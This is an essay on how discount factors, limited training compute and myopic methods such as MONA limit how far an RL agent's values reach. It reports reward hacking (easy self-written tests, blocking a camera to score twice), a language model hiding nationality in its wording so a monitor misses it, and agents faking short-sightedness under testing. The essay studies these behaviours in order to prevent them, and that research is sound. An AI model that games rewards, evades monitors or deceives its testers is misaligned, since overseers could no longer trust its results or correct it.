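A run can also start with values learned in earlier training. If a developer continues the robot's run for another 2 million updates, the possible reach grows from 2,000 decisions to 4,000, and five such stages cover the effective horizon. Counting only the latest stage's compute would then give a reach of 2,000, when the actual reach could be 10,000. OpenAI Five's developers trained it this way for ten months. More than twenty times, they changed the game, the inputs or the network and transferred the old weights to the new version, which they called surgery. For example, they set the weights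 for a new input to zero, so that the network behaved exactly as before until training changed those weights. Because one network produced both the actions and the values, each new version started with the values of the last.

A language model's critic usually starts as a copy of a model trained on a large amount of text, much of which describes what people do and what happens years later as a result. The critic may therefore be able to tell a promising plan from a bad one before temporal-difference learning has passed any reward information backward.

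### OpenAI Five's fourteen-minute horizon

A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five chose an action every 0.133 seconds, so a game had about 20,000 steps. Berner and colleagues measure the horizon in seconds of game time, as 0.133/(1 − γ), and raised it from 60 to 840 seconds during training. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives the discount as 1 − 1/6,300, which is a horizon of 6,300 steps, or about 840 seconds.

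The run had more than enough updates for values to extend that far. PPO used λ = 0.95. If the critic's targets used it too, each target covered about 20 steps on average, so covering the horizon of 6,300 steps took about 315 successive backups. The run had more than 220,000 iterations of 32 gradient steps each, so the values could have covered the whole horizon even if each iteration had moved the estimates only 0.14% of the way to their targets.

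Berner and colleagues tested whether a longer horizon helped by taking an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continuing its training with different horizons. Longer horizons gave a higher win rate against the original agent, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains got smaller. They conclude that their training could assign credit over those times. The evidence is indirect, because a longer horizon also changes the relative weight of rewards only a few minutes away. The agent also received many small rewards, for example for collecting resources, so it didn't have to learn everything from the final result.

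More direct evidence comes from a separate output of the network, which predicted the probability of winning without any discount. It learned from segments of play about 30 seconds long. If the game ended within a segment, the target was the result. Otherwise, the target was the network's own prediction at the end of the segment. The result of a 45-minute game therefore had to pass through nearly 80 chained backups to reach the opening seconds. Berner and colleagues report that the predictions reached some accuracy and calibration, and that they could use predictions from the first few frames to choose a team. In one match, the program's estimate of its chances rose from 52.8% to 65.1% when the world champions picked their first character, before play began.

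However, strong play did not require a very long horizon. Berner and colleagues later trained another agent from scratch with about a fifth of the compute and a horizon of at most 360 seconds. It won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

So the discount probably limited how far ahead OpenAI Five's value function accounted for rewards. The effective horizon of 6,300 steps was less than a third of the length of a game, and at the start of a game, a win 20,000 steps away had only about 4% of its full weight.

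The same system trained its network's memory by following the effect of each weight back through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds. This limits how directly the network learns what to remember, but not how far reward information can travel, because the critic passes that information from one segment to the next.

### Missing values and wrong values

An agent with a short reach is indifferent to distant rewards only if the values beyond its reach are the same for all its options. Under the k-step interpretation, an estimate after k sweeps still includes the initial value of the state the agent reaches after k steps, multiplied by γ^k. With γ = 0.9999 and k = 2,000, 82% of that initial value remains in the estimate.

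If all starting values are zero, the leftover is zero too, and the agent ignores anything further away. If the starting values come from an earlier task, the agent may still pursue that task's distant goals. Suppose a developer trained the robot to fetch valuable objects and now wants it to clean instead. After only 2,000 backups with the new rewards, its estimates use the new rewards for the next 2,000 decisions and the old values for everything later, so a jewellery box ten minutes away can still attract it.

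Accumulated error has a different effect from missing values. Suppose that at a fork, the left path leads to a reward of 1 after 3,000 steps, worth 0.74 after discounting, and the right path leads to nothing. If the reward information has not arrived, both estimates are still at their starting point. If it has arrived through 3,000 inaccurate backups, the estimates could be 0.2 for the left and 1.1 for the right. The agent would then choose the right path, even over an immediate reward of 0.5, to pursue a distant reward that does not exist.

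The one-step critics in Abraham and colleagues' giant-maze runs overestimated values in this way. An agent with errors like these could work hard to reach a distant state for no good reason. For someone who wants a system that gives no weight to the distant future, such an agent is worse than one with a short-sighted value function.

### From the value function to the agent

An agent can pursue distant goals even if its value function doesn't account for them. The most obvious way is to look ahead with a model of the environment before acting, but the training signal can also include information about long-term outcomes.

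AI safety researchers have debated this point with regard to training with γ = 0, in which the agent learns to maximize only its immediate reward. Such an agent does something useful over many steps only if an overseer scores each action according to how good its later effects are likely to be. Critics of the method point out that for any such score M(s, a), there is an ordinary reward function with the same optimal behaviour:

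R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max over a′ of M(s′, a′)

In the corridor, suppose the overseer scores every action with its true value for γ = 0.99. Fifty squares from the end, a step forward scores 0.605 and a step back 0.593. The formula turns these scores into the corridor's original reward, which is zero for every move except the last, which gets 1. An agent trained on the scores with γ = 0 therefore learns to walk to the end, just as a far-sighted one does.

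The agent trained on scores also learns much faster, since it needs no chain of backups. With α = 0.1, every estimate passes half its true value after seven updates, however far it is from the end. So if the reward for each action already includes a prediction of its long-term results, limited compute does not make the agent short-sighted. Developers often train language models with a reward model that scores whole answers, and those scores will reflect long-term effects if the people whose judgements trained the reward model cared about them.

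The critics add that planning can help such an agent, because it can find the actions that the overseer will score highly. Defenders of myopic training largely accept this and agree that training with γ = 0 need not produce an agent that thinks only about the next step. They argue that mistakes do less harm under myopic training. If a reward for collecting berries has a small flaw, an agent that maximizes total reward may seize all the land where berries grow. An overseer who has to approve each step would see the agent starting to seize land and disapprove.

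The critics reply that an overseer good enough to train a highly capable agent has to predict where each action leads, and that such predictions make manipulation possible. In one example, an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer predicts how the book will continue, and the propaganda in the predicted text influences the score. An overseer who can't predict the later text in enough detail to be influenced by it may also be unable to tell whether the book will be good.

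Much of this disagreement depends on whether the overseer is more capable than the agent. But the defence doesn't apply to an accidental limit, because it requires somebody to examine each step, and nobody does that just because a training run is short.

Carlsmith gives another reason why short-sighted training may not produce a short-sighted agent. He calls the period over which training directly pressures a model to care about consequences the "incentivized episode". Suppose this episode lasts ten minutes, and training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects in that time. The model could come to want as many coins as possible within ten minutes, or over all time. Both goals may earn the same reward, and training might favour the unlimited one, for example because it is simpler. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which has run for only a few billion years and so can't have selected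 people for caring about the next trillion years, though some people do.

Training does push against long-term goals when they conflict with short-term ones. A model that gives up coins now for coins next year earns less and gets corrected, unless it is behaving well during training as part of a longer plan. A short reach, like a short episode, shortens the time over which training exerts pressure but doesn't guarantee that the resulting goals stop there. The concern is weaker for an agent that just picks the action with the largest Q estimate, because its goals are little more than those estimates. A large language model raises more concern because it can also imitate the many people in its training text who plan years ahead.

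Selection between whole agents can reward foresight without any value function. In Carlsmith's example, a developer trains 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and keeps the one that does best in the last game. An agent that sacrificed early games to do better in the last one would have an advantage, even if no update to its weights took later games into account. In some set-ups, he expects this pressure to be much weaker than the pressure from ordinary training.

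Carlsmith also reports an experiment by Krueger and colleagues (2020) in which an agent chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. Each day was a separate episode, so a learner that ignores later episodes should take the point. Simple policy-gradient agents learned to do so. Of the five Q-learning agents that Carlsmith shows, three also learned to take the point, but two gave almost 90% of the time. This is probably because Q-learning keeps a running average of the reward for each choice. While the agent mostly gives, it starts nearly every day with 10 points from the day before, so the average for giving stays high.

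### Limits set on purpose

A developer who wants a short-sighted agent can lower γ. The weight of later rewards then shrinks with distance but never reaches zero. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 that lies 40 steps away counts for about 1.5, more than an immediate reward of 1. Under M-step myopia, by contrast, rewards past the chosen number of steps have no influence on the objective.

Farquhar and colleagues propose myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), which trains an agent to maximize only its reward for the current step. That reward is the sum of the ordinary reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The estimate must not depend on what actually happens later. They aim to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want, through several steps that work only in combination.

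The MONA paper reports two experiments with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, both on two-step tasks. In one, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program, which was rewarded according to how many of those tests it passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivially easy tests, which made the second step's reward easy to get. Training with MONA earned less reward but led to better results on separate, thorough tests that the model had not written.

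In the other experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, without triggering a monitor that looked for mentions of it. When they changed only the nationality in an application, this model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance did not change, and it scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

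The third experiment bears most directly on limited compute. In a small grid, an agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole for a reward of 1, with a penalty of 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode once it detected a box going in. An agent could block the camera with one box, then push both into the hole and collect the reward twice. Farquhar and colleagues computed the agent's behaviour by value iteration and varied its optimization horizon. With accurate approval, the fully myopic agent did the task properly, and agents with longer horizons blocked the camera. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance and no cheating.

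Since M steps of value iteration give an M-step horizon, the same results describe what happens when a run stops at different points in training. With noisy approval, a run that stopped very early would fail at the task, one that stopped somewhat later would do it properly, and a longer one would cheat. A developer who relied on limited compute to prevent cheating would have to stop in the middle range without knowing where that range was.

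MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that stores the expected answer for each test. The overseer also has to judge each step on its apparent merits. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on what a frozen copy of the model did next with the loan summary, the model went back to encoding nationality. And an agent trained this way will not discover good strategies that its overseer can't recognize, such as move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025. They also say that MONA removes a training incentive to cheat over several steps, but that the agent may still do so for other reasons.

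| Limit | Reward beyond the limit | Effect of more training on the limit | Guidance about later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low discount | counts a little | none | none |
| MONA | doesn't count | none | the overseer's approval |
| Limited compute | doesn't count, but old values may | moves further out | none |

Some harmful strategies in the experiments also needed little foresight, and two of the three took only two steps. The robot with a reach of 2,000 decisions is short-sighted compared with its objective, but it can see more than far enough for strategies like these. Limited compute could at most rule out harmful strategies whose rewards come much later.

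Developers also have reasons to remove any compute limit they find because, as Carlsmith notes, customers want systems that pursue long-term goals. He argues that short-sighted systems can do much of this work. For example, if someone wants to make a billion dollars legally within a year and can recognize a good next step but can't think of one, an AI system that cares only about immediate approval could propose the steps one at a time. Carlsmith acknowledges that training systems directly on the long-term goal may still be more competitive.

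### What a developer would have to measure

The number of backups gives an upper limit on how far rewards have travelled through the chain, but it ignores generalization and inherited values. The TD loss is not a reliable measure either, because it can be small while half the values are still missing. A developer who wanted to rely on a compute limit to keep a value function short-sighted would have to measure directly how far rewards have travelled.

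One way is to train two copies of the agent that differ only in a single distant reward, and then compare their values at states d steps before it. If the reward differs by Δ, the values should differ by γ^(d−1)Δ once learning is complete. The response is the share of this difference that the two runs actually show:

response(d) = (V_changed − V_original) / (γ^(d−1) Δ)

The reach is the greatest distance at which the response is at least one half. For forward passes through a long corridor with α = 0.1, the response after 1,000 passes would be about 0.9 at d = 88, 0.5 at d = 100 and 0.1 at d = 112. If discounting were the limit instead, the response would stay near 1 at every distance, although the values would become tiny.

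Because of noise, the test needs many runs at long distances. If estimates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 and the expected difference is 0.37, the developer would need about 60 pairs of runs to bring the standard error below half of that difference. Making the changed reward ten times as large would reduce this to a single pair, though a larger reward may also change how the agent explores.

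The developer would have to place the changed reward in both familiar and unfamiliar surroundings, since a network may carry value over between states that look alike. If the agent started from earlier weights, the test would also have to cover the old goals. For example, the developer could check whether the cleaning robot still assigns a high value to states that lead to the jewellery box.

Learned values are only part of the evidence about whether an agent is short-sighted, and methods such as GRPO don't learn any. Another way to test for it is to offer the agent a small reward now or a larger one after d steps, and record the d at which it stops waiting for the larger one. The agent should be allowed its usual planning or written reasoning during the test, because either can extend its foresight far beyond that of its values. An agent that understood it was being tested could still choose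 the small reward to appear short-sighted.

The measurements would also go out of date. The household robot's possible reach grows by one decision every 1,000 updates. If a test finds that its reach is 500 decisions too short for some dangerous strategy, the margin is at least 500,000 updates, provided that only the chain of backups extends its values. Switching to 20-step returns would cut that margin to 25,000 updates.
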